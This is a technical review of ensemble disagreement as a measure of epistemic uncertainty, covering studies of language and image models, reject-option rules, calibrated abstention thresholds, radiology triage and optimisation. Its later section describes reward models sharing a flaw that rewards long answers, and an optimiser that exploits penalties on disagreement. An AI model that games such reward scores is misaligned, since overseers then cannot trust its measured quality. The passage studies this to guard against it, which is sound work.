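Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether the members disagree where they are most wrong, which an average over all text doesn't show. They used a stronger model's predictions as a stand-in for the truth. For the largest models tested in four public families, spread explained 27% to 54% of the variation in reducible loss between passages, compared with 10% to 27% for one member's entropy. For the character models, entropy explained more than spread. Disagreement can therefore be informative in large language models, but this test doesn't count any errors that the stronger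 model shares with the members.

If the visible fraction keeps rising, ensembles should eventually predict better than a single larger model. An ensemble predicts better when its spread exceeds the gain from using the same resources on one model. Most ensembles in the study still predicted ordinary text worse than the single model, consistent with Abe and colleagues' doubts about the need for ensembles, but many predicted specialised material better. For pairs of Pythia models trained on a fixed amount of data, the predicted point at which the ensemble overtakes the single model is between 2.9 trillion and 1,600 trillion parameters per member.

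### Earlier reports of collapse

Earlier studies treated falling disagreement as a failure. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, expected epistemic uncertainty to rise with model size, because a larger model can fit the same data in more ways. They trained ensembles of ten simple networks, as well as networks with Monte Carlo dropout, and varied the networks' width and the number of training images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, mutual information fell as the networks became wider.

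Fellaji and Pennerath expected mutual information on CIFAR-10 to peak for wide networks with few training images, but it was low in this region, which they called the "epistemic uncertainty hole". When they used mutual information to tell CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers, the AUROC there was below 0.5, meaning the members tended to disagree more on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones. The same happened with small networks trained on many images, which they could not explain.

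They also did not explain the hole itself. All the CIFAR-10 networks trained for 200 epochs, so those trained on fewer images received fewer updates and may have stayed closer to their initial, low-confidence predictions. If so, each member was uncertain because it had trained too little, and this shared uncertainty appeared as expected member entropy. The 2023 results of Wimmer, Sale and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. Their ensembles had high expected member entropy when trained on 1% of CIFAR-10, and mutual information rose when the training set doubled.

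Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, offered an explanation for the effect of width. Take again the lesion to which half of all plausible models give a 0.95 probability of malignancy and half give 0.05, with a mutual information of 0.495 nats. Now let each member be the average of two models drawn at random. Half of these averages are 0.5, and the mutual information among a large number of them is only 0.247. With averages of four models it is 0.114, and it approaches 0 as the groups grow. The chain rule for mutual information accounts for the difference:

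disagreement among all models = disagreement between groups + mean disagreement within groups

Comparing the group averages measures only the disagreement between groups. Total uncertainty stays at 0.693 throughout, so the disagreement within groups becomes part of the expected member entropy.

Kirsch found this effect in 24 image classifiers divided into groups of up to twelve. As the groups got larger, they disagreed less with one another about unfamiliar photographs, and those photographs became slightly harder to detect as unfamiliar. Kirsch proposed that a wide network is an implicit ensemble, because its layers average over many internal units. If so, several wide networks would disagree less for the same reason that larger groups do.

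The evidence for implicit ensembles is suggestive but weak. Kirsch trained ten masks for one wide digit classifier, each of which kept a different selection of its weights. The ten resulting networks disagreed with each other nearly as much as the members of a separately trained ensemble. But the training rewarded differences between the masks, which may have created some of this disagreement. A simpler extraction method gave mixed results on large pretrained vision models. Kirsch accepts that the experiments do not prove the hypothesis.

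In the theory of infinitely wide networks, different initial weights lead to the same predictor only if the networks' initial outputs are the same. Kirsch also points to this theory, but describes all initial weights as leading to the same predictor. In the formula that Huang and colleagues derived for extremely wide networks, each trained network's predictions still depend partly on its random initial function, so members can disagree away from the training data.

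The visible fraction is the members' disagreement divided by their reducible loss, so it can rise even as disagreement falls. Kirsch measured disagreement alone, as did Fellaji and Pennerath, whereas Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the fraction. Between the smallest and largest Delphi models, disagreement fell by 48%, but the estimated reducible loss fell by 66%, so the fraction rose.

Disagreement can become a better signal even as it shrinks. When Kirsch made the digit classifiers 128 times wider, their disagreement, measured by mutual information, fell from 0.040 to 0.010 on digits and from 0.228 to 0.110 on photographs of clothing. The ratio of disagreement on clothing to disagreement on digits therefore rose from about 6 to about 12, and the AUROC for telling the two apart rose from 0.824 to 0.848. A threshold on disagreement needs to be reset when moving to a larger model, because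 the old one will probably be too high.

This does not resolve the problem with small datasets. That problem appeared in wide networks trained on few images, while the character models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used to fit their size laws had at least 50 bytes of text per parameter. Even in the largest seed ensembles in their study, about 85% or more of the members' reducible loss did not show up as disagreement.

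### Members that branch from one run

To save computation, an engineer can train one network part of the way, copy it and train each copy further on the remaining data in a different order. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much disagreement this loses, using character models with up to 170 million parameters. If the copies share the first b of T units of training, the fraction of spread lost, compared with fully separate runs, is approximately

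0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

Branching halfway through training loses about 63% of the spread. For a pair of models, it saves only a quarter of the training computation, because the two models share half of one run. At most model sizes, pairs that branched after 0.5% of training kept 90% to 95% of the spread of separate runs, and pairs that branched after 62.5% kept 25% to 38%.

The formula is only an approximation over the range tested. It predicts a loss of 86% for copies that share all their training, when the loss must be 100%. Each size also had only one parent run and one separate run, so the results don't show how much the loss varies between repetitions.

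LoRA adapters lost still more of the spread. Pairs of adapters trained on top of a model that had completed 62.5% of its training had 9% to 18% of the spread of separate runs. Even with the rank raised to half the width of the network, they had less than half the spread of fully trained copies. The adapters also had a different optimiser setup, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rank. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that methods such as SWAG, which collect models from the end of a single run, have the same weakness, but did not test this. If the shared run has learned something false, most of the models taken from it may repeat the error.

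### When training removes or inflates disagreement

Young proved two theorems about ensembles whose members differ only in their random seeds. In the first, disagreement collapses although the uncertainty remains. For example, 90% of lesions might be malignant at half of clinics and 10% at the other half, with nothing in the available data to show which kind a new clinic is. A faithful set of posterior samples would then contain equal numbers of members predicting 0.9 and 0.1, with a mutual information of 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats.

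Now suppose each member trains on many simulated clinics of both kinds. The prediction with the lowest expected loss is 0.5, so every well-trained member learns to predict 0.5. The members then no longer disagree, even though the kind of clinic is still unknown. Young used this type of construction to argue that epistemic uncertainty need not be reducible, and also simulated an equivalent problem. In ensembles of eight small networks, mutual information fell from 0.231 nats after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000, while the true value stayed at 0.368.

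The collapse theorem has three assumptions:

- The model family contains the ideal average prediction, which is the only minimiser of the expected loss.
- Training gets arbitrarily close to that minimiser, whatever the seed.
- The measure of disagreement is bounded and continuous, and is 0 when all members agree.

Mutual information meets the last condition when there are finitely many classes. The first two conditions describe networks that train on an effectively unlimited supply of tasks, and Young also applies the theorem to models that learn from examples in their input. An ordinary classifier trained on one dataset does not meet the first two, because its training loss does not determine its predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Large language models may come closer, but models trained from different random seeds still disagree measurably at nearly 10 billion parameters.

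The second theorem covers linear models with more weights than training examples and no noise in the labels. For example, suppose a model with two weights predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example is x = (1, 0) with the label 3. Training moves w₁ to 3 but doesn't change w₂, because w₂ has no effect on this example. The prediction for a new input (0, 1) is therefore the initial value of w₂. If the engineer draws the initial weights from a Gaussian with standard deviation α, the ensemble's variance on that input is α². A Bayesian whose prior for w₂ has standard deviation τ would report a variance of τ².

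In general, the ensemble's variance is α² times the squared length of the part of the input that the training examples leave undetermined, where α is a setting of the training procedure. This variance is too large or too small by a factor of (α/τ)². Young's experiments, with 60 weights and 20 examples, matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%.

In the linear case, if every weight has the same prior spread, the ensemble's variance and the Bayesian variance differ only by a constant factor, so they rank new inputs in the same order. Young's conclusion that ensemble disagreement reflects the training procedure and not epistemic uncertainty is therefore too strong for this case. The ensemble could still identify the inputs about which the data provide the least information, but its variance values would have no fixed meaning, and a threshold chosen for one ensemble could not be used for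 another with a different α.

Ordinary deep ensembles do not fully meet the conditions of either theorem, and Young places them between the two cases. Engineers stop training after a finite time, tune the initial scale and often use weight decay, which would shrink w₂ in the example. Deep networks also learn their own features, unlike linear models. The theorems therefore do not give the size of the error in an ordinary ensemble, but they are consistent with Jain and Bates's finding that most of the disagreement in their networks came from the seed and not from resampling the data.

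### When shortcuts produce disagreement

Shortcuts that models learn can either hide or expose gaps in what they have learned. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) sorted handwritten digits into three classes (1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9) and coloured the training images red, green or blue according to class. They trained ensembles of three small networks and tested them on uncoloured zeros, a digit absent from the training data.

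When every training image was coloured, each member gave nearly all its probability to one class for most of the zeros, but the members chose different classes, so mutual information was close to its maximum. Without colour, both the uncertainty within members and the disagreement between them varied. Wimmer and colleagues relate this to the dispute about what maximum ignorance looks like. Ignorance appeared as opposite certainties when there was a strong shortcut, as with the coin that is either two-headed or two-tailed, and looked more like a belief spread over many possibilities when there wasn't.

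They reason that there is only one true relation between image and class, so confident members that contradict one another cannot all have found it. The accuracy results support the claim that the networks relied on colour. On uncoloured digits of the kinds seen in training, networks trained without colour were 97% accurate, while those trained with colour on every image were 41% accurate, close to the 33% expected from guessing. When only half of the training images were coloured, accuracy was 95%.

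The members disagreed because the test images lacked the shortcut. They had learned little else, and their different seeds led them to different guesses. A misleading shortcut could instead make them agree, and all three networks might confidently put a red 8 in the class of digits 1 to 3. Wimmer and colleagues did not test wrongly coloured digits, but they acknowledge that members can agree on the same shortcut. They saw a hint of this with a subtler cue. When every training image contained a single coloured pixel, the members began to agree more in later epochs.

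For the lesion classifier, disagreement might therefore expose the ruler shortcut on photographs without rulers. It would be less likely to do so on a photograph of a benign lesion beside a ruler, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

### What each remedy can expose

Training every member from scratch can expose errors that come from a common initial run, because one member may have learned a wrong association that another did not. Training from scratch doesn't help with errors that every run makes because of the data or the model family.

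Varying the architecture can expose the limits of one model family. In the x² example, adding a member that can fit curves would produce disagreement at x = 0. The new member must be able to represent functions that the others cannot, so a wider network of the same kind may add little. Models with different architectures can still learn the same wrong labels, and they may all rely on the same simple shortcut.

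Training the models on different datasets can expose faulty labels and shortcuts that occur in only some of those datasets. A network trained on data from a clinic that never uses rulers would have no reason to rely on them. Training some models only on simulated high-risk clinics and others only on low-risk ones could also restore the disagreement lost in Young's first case.

The evidence that such variety helps language models is limited. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues paired models from two generations of the Qwen family, which differ in training data and procedure. The fitted spread for these pairs at 10 billion parameters is about 0.022 nats per byte, compared with 0.016 for Delphi models that differ only in their seeds. But Qwen and Delphi are different families, so variety may not be the reason for the larger spread. Within the DataDecide family, including ensembles trained with five different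 recipes barely changed the fitted law. Ensemble members of unequal quality also disagree partly because some are worse, and pooling them may not improve on the best one.

An engineer can also reward members for disagreeing. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried this on models that branched late from a common run. The spread more than doubled, but the members' predictions became worse, which cancelled 93% to 106% of the gain. The reward mostly created new errors and exposed few old ones. Wimmer and colleagues point to methods that encourage disagreement on out-of-distribution data. This is a more promising way to reveal shortcuts because the shortcut and the true feature can occur separately in such data.

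A density check measures how unusual an input is compared with the training data, without using the predictions. It can therefore flag an unfamiliar input on which all members agree, whatever caused the agreement. The Mahalanobis score is one such check, and Mucsányi and colleagues found a weakness in it under stronger corruptions. A density check that uses features from the same network that makes the predictions can also miss any difference those features leave out. Density checks cannot detect errors on familiar kinds of input, such as a common type of lesion that is mislabeled in the training set.

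If every available dataset contains the same mistake, using more varied members or a density check may not reveal it. The user then needs labels from an independent source, such as biopsies of lesions that the members confidently agree about.

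## Deciding when to accept, withhold or investigate a prediction

A biopsy or a dermatologist's review of a photograph costs money, so anyone who uses the lesion classifier has to weigh the cost of checking a prediction against the harm a mistake could do. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) credits the basic rule for doing this to C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970.

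### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing and withholding the answer costs c. If the system names class k, the probability of an error is 1 − p_m(k) according to member m. Averaging over the members gives the expected cost of that answer:

(1/M) × [(1 − p₁(k)) + … + (1 − p_M(k))] = 1 − p̄(k)

The best class to name is the one with the highest average probability, so the lowest expected cost is 1 minus the average confidence. Answering is worthwhile if this is no more than c:

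answer if average confidence ≥ 1 − c

With c = 0.1, the system accepts a prediction only if its average confidence is at least 0.9. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the probability doesn't have to be exact. If c is 0.2, for example, confidences of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both are above 0.8.

When some mistakes are worse than others, the user compares c with the expected loss of the best available action. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) gives this general form of the rule. In the earlier example, an unnecessary biopsy has a loss of 1 and a missed malignant lesion has a loss of 10. If the average probability of malignancy is 0.08, the expected loss is 0.8 for skipping the biopsy and 0.92 for ordering it. If referring the case has a loss of c = 0.5, the clinic should refer it,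 even though the average confidence that the lesion is benign is 0.92.

Both forms of the rule depend only on the average prediction. Inputs A and B each have an expected error of 0.5, so the system withholds both if c is below 0.5 and answers both otherwise. As this would suggest, *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) found that, on a set of photographs in 100 classes, the probability of the top class was better than mutual information for deciding which predictions to reject but worse for detecting unfamiliar photographs.

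### What an investigation is worth

A and B differ once the user can investigate a prediction as well as accept or withhold it. Suppose a laboratory test can establish whether lesions like B are usually malignant or usually benign, and so which members are right. If the system has to give an answer, the zero-one measure of disagreement is the most that the test can reduce the expected error. This measure is 0.45 on B, where the expected error falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and 0 on A. The calculation assumes that one of the members is right.

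The test is worth less when the user can withhold the prediction, because they no longer have to risk an error of 0.5. Suppose withholding carries a loss of 0.2, the test carries a loss of 0.05, and the user can still withhold after the test.

| Input | Answer now | Withhold | Test first | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25 | Withhold |
| B | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 | Test |
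| C | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06 | Answer |

These are expected costs according to the members. The real cost of answering C is 1, and nothing in the calculation warns the user.

Few tests completely settle which model is right. A biopsy of one other lesion just like B would leave an expected error of 0.095 on the next one, so it is worth 0.405 per later lesion. A biopsy of the lesion in question gives the diagnosis directly. It removes the whole error on A as well as on B, so it is worth 0.5 in both cases if the system must otherwise answer. Disagreement therefore measures the value of learning which model is right, and a case with no disagreement may still be well worth examining.

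*JUCAL* (2026) suggests totalling each of the two kinds of uncertainty over a set of new cases to help decide whether to spend a budget on more labelled examples or on more measurements of each case.

### A rule based on disagreement alone

Franc and Paplham propose a rule that does accept predictions because disagreement is low. It counts only the regret, which is the loss beyond what someone who knew the right model would suffer, and withholds the answer if the expected regret exceeds a penalty δ for withholding. This expected regret is the measure of disagreement derived earlier from the user's loss, such as mutual information for logarithmic loss. The rule gives an answer for A whatever the penalty, because even someone who knew the right model could do no better there than a coin toss.

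This is sensible if withheld cases go to an expert who knows the right model but faces the same noise. The expected loss from referring a case is the fee plus the expert's own expected error, which is 0.5 on A and 0.05 on B. Referral is worthwhile only if it reduces the expected error by more than the fee, and on A it doesn't reduce the error at all. But the rule only compares accepting the prediction with asking the expert. If the clinic has a safe alternative, such as monitoring the lesion for a month, low disagreement doesn't justify acting on a prediction that is no more accurate than a coin toss.

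Some users want to limit both quantities. Paplhám and colleagues considered a user who answers as many inputs as possible while keeping the average loss and the average regret among the answered inputs below two set limits. They proved that the best rule has the form

answer if (1 − λ) × noise + λ × regret ≤ threshold

with λ between 1/2 and 1. Here, noise is the loss that would remain with the right model. At λ = 1/2, the rule uses total expected loss, as Chow's does. At λ = 1, it uses regret alone, which is best only when the limit on loss has no effect. Regret never counts for less than noise because it adds to both of the quantities that the user wants to limit.

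The theorem applies to the true noise and regret, but the members' outputs provide only estimates of them. Paplhám and colleagues tested fourteen methods on images that many people had labelled, and treated the proportions of human labels as the truth. On most datasets, total loss and regret ranked the images similarly, so a single score was almost enough. On two datasets where the rankings clearly differed, the best weighted sum of a method's two estimates came only slightly closer to the ideal rule than its best single estimate did, with a median gap 4% smaller on one dataset and 9% smaller on the other. Current estimates of disagreement therefore add little, even where they have a separate role in theory.

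### Reasons to use disagreement anyway

Chow's rule is optimal when the models' average probabilities are right, but these may contain errors that disagreement among the models reveals. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs poorly when the probability estimates contain large errors. Suppose two groups of lesions both have an average confidence of 0.9. The models agree closely on the first group, where 8% of predictions are wrong, and disagree on the second, where 25% are wrong. A user who considers a withheld prediction 0.15 times as bad as a wrong one should accept predictions only for the first group, but Chow's rule accepts both because their average confidence implies a 10% error rate.

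Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, identifies a condition under which disagreement cannot improve on Chow's rule. The condition, called epistemic calibration, holds if the frequency of each outcome among all inputs that receive the same set of member predictions always equals the average prediction. Hoarau proves that the spread of the predictions then carries no information about the label beyond the average.

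A user can check for such a failure by taking held-out cases with similar average confidence, sorting them by disagreement and comparing the error rates. If the rates differ, the user can fit a simple model that predicts errors from average confidence and disagreement, then apply Chow's rule to the resulting probability. Disagreement then helps to estimate the chance of an error, but the decision still depends on the consequences of each choice.

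Disagreement can be a poor guide to error on unfamiliar inputs, where the argument for using it is most appealing because average confidence is least reliable. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) studied five networks, trained from different seeds, that predict what will follow from an agent's actions. The rank correlation between disagreement and prediction error was 0.678 on data from policies for the task, but 0.027 on data from random behaviour. Combining disagreement with a measure of closeness to the training data ranked errors better overall than disagreement alone. Abe and colleagues found similar reason for caution about deep ensembles in tests on unfamiliar images.

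A second reason is that many people dislike ambiguity, which means not knowing the odds. They would rather bet on a coin known to be fair than on one of unknown bias. Averaging over the members does account for epistemic uncertainty, so *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) goes too far in arguing that this uncertainty cannot be "priced in" when the goal is to minimise expected loss. But the average treats epistemic uncertainty the same as noise, and a user may be more averse to epistemic uncertainty.

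One way to do so is to judge each prediction by the least favourable model. Suppose four models each give one lesion a 0.9 probability of being benign, and give a second lesion probabilities of 1, 1, 1 and 0.6. The average is 0.9 for both lesions, so the expected error of calling either one benign is 0.1. If the penalty for withholding is 0.2, Chow's rule accepts both predictions. The worst-case rule accepts the first, where the highest expected error under any model is 0.1, but withholds the second, where it is 0.4.

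This is a legitimate choice, but it doesn't lower the error rate if the averages are well calibrated. It also lets one badly trained member block an answer, and adding members can only make the rule stricter. The rule still answers C, because the worst case covers only the models in the set.

### One hundred decisions

The third reason applies only when a user makes many decisions with the same models. Suppose a clinic has 100 lesions like A and calls them all benign. Each call independently has a 50% chance of being wrong, so the clinic can expect 50 errors, and usually between 40 and 60.

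Now suppose the clinic has 100 lesions like B, and that the same members are right about all of them. The clinic makes about 5 errors if the members that predict 0.05 are right, and about 95 if the members that predict 0.95 are right. The expected number is still 50, but the probability of more than 60 errors is about 50%, compared with about 2% for lesions like A.

If every error does the same harm and nobody checks the results, the difference doesn't affect the total expected harm. It matters if harm grows faster than the number of errors, for example because a clinic can treat a few delayed cancers but not 95 at once. It also matters if the clinic learns the outcomes as it goes, because it can then reweight the members after each biopsy and change its answer. If it gets a result after every lesion, the expected number of errors on 100 lesions like B falls from 50 to about 5.6, but on 100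 lesions like A it remains 50.

To see this difference, one needs a joint prediction, which gives a probability to a whole set of outcomes:

p(y₁, …, yₙ) = (1/M) × Σ_m [p_m(y₁) × … × p_m(yₙ)]

To find the probability that two lesions are both malignant, a system has to multiply their probabilities within each model before averaging across models. The result is 0.25 for two lesions like A and about 0.45 for two like B, although each lesion alone has a probability of 0.5. A system that stores only the average prediction for each lesion cannot calculate the 0.45.

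*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) shows how this changes a choice. A service has to recommend two of four films to a viewer who is equally likely to be either of two types. The first type is almost certain to enjoy film 1 and dislike film 2, and the reverse is true of the second type. Films 3 and 4 appeal moderately to both types. Individually, films 3 and 4 are better recommendations, because the viewer has a 0.62 probability of enjoying each, compared with 0.5 for film 1 or film 2. But if the service recommends films 3 and 4 together, there is a more than 10% chance that the viewer enjoys neither, whereas the viewer will almost certainly enjoy one of films 1 and 2.

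Wen and colleagues also proved a bound on the reward lost by acting on an imperfect joint prediction. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the expected KL divergence from the exact posterior's joint prediction to the system's is d, then acting on the system's prediction loses at most √(2d) in expected reward compared with acting on the exact posterior's. The bound does not cover losses caused by a wrong prior or model family, because these affect the exact posterior too.

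Joint predictions also give a fairer test of what using several models adds. In *The Neural Testbed* (2021), most Bayesian methods were not significantly better than a single network at predicting one label at a time, but their quality differed clearly when they predicted ten labels together. These methods may therefore help a lot in planning a large batch, even if they may add nothing to a single isolated decision.

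A similar test uses two independent labels for each input. Among inputs with an average prediction of 0.5, the two labels agree half the time if every input has a true probability of 0.5. They agree about 90% of the time if half of the inputs have a true probability of 0.95 and the other half 0.05. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) uses such pairs to check whether a predictor's stated variance matches how much the true probability varies among inputs, which can't be checked with only one label per input.

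### Choosing the threshold on held-out data

Chow's rule sets the threshold at 1 − c, but only if the user knows c and trusts the probabilities. Many users instead start with an error rate that they can tolerate. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a procedure for this case. It works with any score, including average confidence, disagreement or a combination of the two:

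1. Set aside labelled cases that resemble those in the intended use and that played no part in training the models or building the score.
2. Before looking at the labels, choose the highest acceptable error rate α, the acceptable chance δ that the guarantee fails, and a list of K candidate thresholds.
3. For each threshold, count the cases it accepts, n, and the errors among them, k.
4. From these counts, compute an upper confidence bound on the true error rate, allowing each bound a failure probability of δ/K.
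5. Use the threshold that accepts the most cases while keeping its bound at or below α. If no threshold qualifies, accept nothing.

The exact bound, named after Clopper and Pearson, is the highest error rate at which k or fewer errors among n cases would still have a probability of δ/K. A simpler bound from Hoeffding's inequality is

k/n + √(ln(K/δ) / (2n))

Suppose α and δ are both 0.05 and there are ten candidate thresholds. One of them accepts 1,000 cases with 30 errors. The exact bound is about 4.7%, so the threshold qualifies. Hoeffding's bound of 8.1% would rule it out. With 3 errors among 100 cases, the observed rate is the same but the exact bound is over 10%. Even a threshold with no errors needs at least 104 accepted cases to qualify.

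Dividing δ by K accounts for searching over K thresholds. Each bound fails with probability at most δ/K, so the chance that any of the K bounds fails is at most δ. If none fails, the chosen threshold meets the target. Dong and Shinnou's proof includes this correction, but their printed algorithm leaves it out and takes the candidate thresholds from the calibration scores, so the proof doesn't cover the algorithm as written. The version with a fixed list of thresholds is safer to use.

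The main stated assumption is exchangeability, which means that the order of the calibration and future cases carries no information. But the proof uses a stronger assumption, that the cases are independent draws from one distribution. Ten photographs of the same patient don't count as ten independent cases.

The guarantee applies to the average error rate over accepted cases, so errors can still be concentrated in one group of patients or one type of mistake. If most accepted lesions are benign, a system can meet a 5% error limit while calling most of the accepted melanomas benign. A clinic would therefore need a separate limit for missed melanomas.

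Standard conformal prediction instead guarantees that a set of possible labels, built using held-out cases, contains the true one with a chosen probability. The system can withhold its answer when the set contains more than one label. Other versions decide directly whether to answer. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* that conformal abstention limits wrong answers as a share of all inputs, including those the system doesn't answer. If a system answers 10% of its inputs and gets half of those wrong, its error rate on that measure is 5%, but 50% of the answers users receive are wrong.

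With these procedures, users can safely try disagreement as a score. If disagreement fails to separate errors from correct predictions, few or no thresholds will qualify, and the user will lose coverage rather than accuracy. Errors on inputs like A and C also count against the score if the held-out cases include such inputs.

### When the inputs change

Such guarantees do not hold under arbitrary changes in the inputs. Suppose 90% of accepted cases are easy, with an error rate of 2%, and 10% are hard, with an error rate of 20%. The overall error rate is 3.8%. If half of the accepted cases from a new clinic are hard, the overall rate rises to 11%, even though the models and the threshold are the same. Collecting more calibration data from the old clinic would only give a more precise estimate of the old rate.

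Terven and colleagues observed how a change of dataset affected a language model with 14 billion parameters. They trained a separate component to estimate the probability that each answer was correct, calibrated it on 500 trivia questions and showed only the answers whose estimate exceeded a threshold. On new questions from the same collection, using this component instead of the model's own calibrated confidence raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%.

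They then applied the same component and calibration to a second collection of factual questions. The score gave 0 for withholding an answer and penalised errors more heavily when the required probability was higher. On average, the component scored better than the model's own confidence but below 0, the score for never answering. The calibration method had no finite-sample guarantee, and a guarantee based on the first collection would not have covered the second.

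The remedy is to label a random sample of accepted cases from the new population and repeat the procedure. The sample has to include predictions on which the models confidently agree, because reviewing only withheld cases would miss them. A sudden change in the acceptance rate can give an earlier warning without labels, but errors that the models share may not change that rate.

Recalibrating is easier if the threshold is separate from the model. Some developers instead train a language model to decide when to decline a question. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that retraining one such model with different rewards for declining barely changed its answer rate. At the same answer rate, a threshold on semantic entropy was about as good as the trained model at choosing which answers to withhold. On average, 84.6% of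 the answers withheld using the threshold were wrong, compared with 84.3% for the trained model. The trained model's remaining advantage came from better answers.

### Triage in radiology

The most detailed recent clinical evidence supports thresholds on the average prediction more than thresholds on disagreement. *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident* (Verboom et al., 2025) tested a system that decides whether to recall a woman for further tests when it is confident, and otherwise leaves the mammogram to two radiologists. According to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, the study used 41,469 Dutch screening examinations of 15,522 women, recorded between 2003 and 2018. The examinations included 332 cancers found at screening and 34 found between screening rounds (interval cancers).

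*AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* reports that radiologists would still have had to read 61.9% of the examinations, with recall and cancer detection comparable to standard reading by two radiologists. Healthcare in Europe describes a single cancer found at screening that the system would have missed. One miss among 332 is a rate of 0.3%, but the exact 95% confidence bound used above allows a true rate of up to about 1.4%.

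The strategy's uncertainty score was the entropy of the mean probability of malignancy in the most suspicious region. With two possible outcomes, entropy falls as average confidence rises, so a threshold on one is equivalent to a threshold on the other. The system therefore in effect applied Chow's rule, and the result doesn't show whether disagreement would have helped. The study was also retrospective. Verboom said "We're not there yet" about sending women home without a radiologist's reading, and told RSNA, the radiological society that publishes the journal, that a prospective trial would be the best way to find out how much reading time the strategy saves.

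In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues at Stanford (2025) used agreement between models to monitor software that looks for bleeding in the brain. Stanford HAI explains that their monitor compares the software's output with those of five separate models. The level of agreement can then place each case in a category of increased, similar or decreased confidence, according to Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions*. The monitor suits commercial products because it needs only their outputs, and the group applied it to a detector cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration.

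All six models can make the same mistake, so before a hospital skipped the radiologist's check on scans where the models agree, it would need to measure their error rate on such scans, using its own labelled ones.

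## Using disagreement to limit search and optimisation

A model's mistakes affect which candidates an optimiser selects, whereas they don't affect which scans reach a hospital. The search favours candidates that the model overrates, even when the model's errors average zero over the whole pool.

Suppose 100 molecules differ in true quality with a standard deviation of 1, and a model adds an independent Gaussian error with the same standard deviation to each score. On average, the highest score will be 3.55 above the mean, and 1.77 of that will be error. With 10,000 molecules, the average error in the highest score rises to 2.72. A test on randomly chosen molecules would show an average error of about 0 in both cases. Guarantees for thresholds chosen on held-out data don't help either, because the search changes which inputs the model receives.

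### Four rules for penalising disagreement

A reward model predicts how highly people would rate a language model's answer. Suppose three reward models score three answers. All three rate X as fairly good (5.0, 5.2 and 4.8), but they disagree about Y (9, 6 and 3). They all give Z an 8 when it should get a 2, because they share a flaw, such as scoring long answers too highly.

Let μ be the mean of a candidate's M scores r₁, …, r_M, and s their standard deviation (dividing by M). A designer who doesn't want to rank candidates by μ alone has four main options:

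- **Hard cap:** discard every candidate whose s is above a limit, and rank the rest by μ.
- **Mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation:** rank by μ − k × s.
- **Worst member:** rank by the lowest of the M scores.
- **Entropic average:** rank by −β ln[(1/M) × (e^(−r₁/β) + … + e^(−r_M/β))].

The entropic average weights the lowest scores most heavily because their exponentials are largest. It approaches the worst member's score as β approaches 0, and the plain mean as β grows.

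| Rule | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.00 | 6.00 | 8.00 |
| Hard cap (s at most 1) | 5.00 | discarded | 8.00 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 4.84 | 3.55 | 8.00 |
| Worst member | 4.80 | 3.00 | 8.00 |
| Entropic average (β = 1) | 4.99 | 4.05 | 8.00 |

Y ranks above X by the mean, but below X under all four cautious rules. This reversal depends on the settings, since Y would still rank above X with k below 0.44 or β above about 2.7. Z ranks first under every rule at any setting, because there is no disagreement about Z to penalise.

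With a penalty, a strong optimiser can offset even large disagreement by finding an answer with a high enough mean. For example, an answer with scores of 30, 20 and 10 has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 8.2. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves 11.8, so this answer beats Z although the models disagree about it far more than about Y. A cap rules this out, but it ignores differences in disagreement among candidates below the limit.

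### Designing molecules

Notin, Hernández-Lobato and Gal (2021), in *Improving black-box optimization in VAE latent space using decoder uncertainty*, capped decoder uncertainty when designing molecules. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has two networks: an encoder that turns a molecule into a short list of numbers, or a point in a "latent space", and a decoder that turns such a point back into a molecule. An optimiser can search this continuous space more easily than a huge list of separate molecules. But far from the points that correspond to training molecules, the decoder may produce text that describes no possible molecule.

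Notin and colleagues limited how much different versions of the decoder could disagree about its output. They obtained these versions with Monte Carlo dropout and used mutual information to measure their disagreement at each point. Because the limit applies only to the decoder, it doesn't protect against errors in the model that predicts the desired property. They suggest adding that model's uncertainty in future work.

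The decoder wrote each molecule as a string of up to 120 characters from a set of 34, so nobody can sum over all possible outputs. Notin and colleagues estimate the mutual information by importance sampling, which draws mostly the outputs that matter and corrects for drawing them more often. Their procedure is equivalent to these steps:

1. Pick a version of the decoder at random and generate a string with it.
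2. Compute the probability p_m of that string under each of M versions, and the average p̄.
3. Compute the mean over the versions of (p_m/p̄) × ln(p_m/p̄).
4. Repeat for N strings and average the results.

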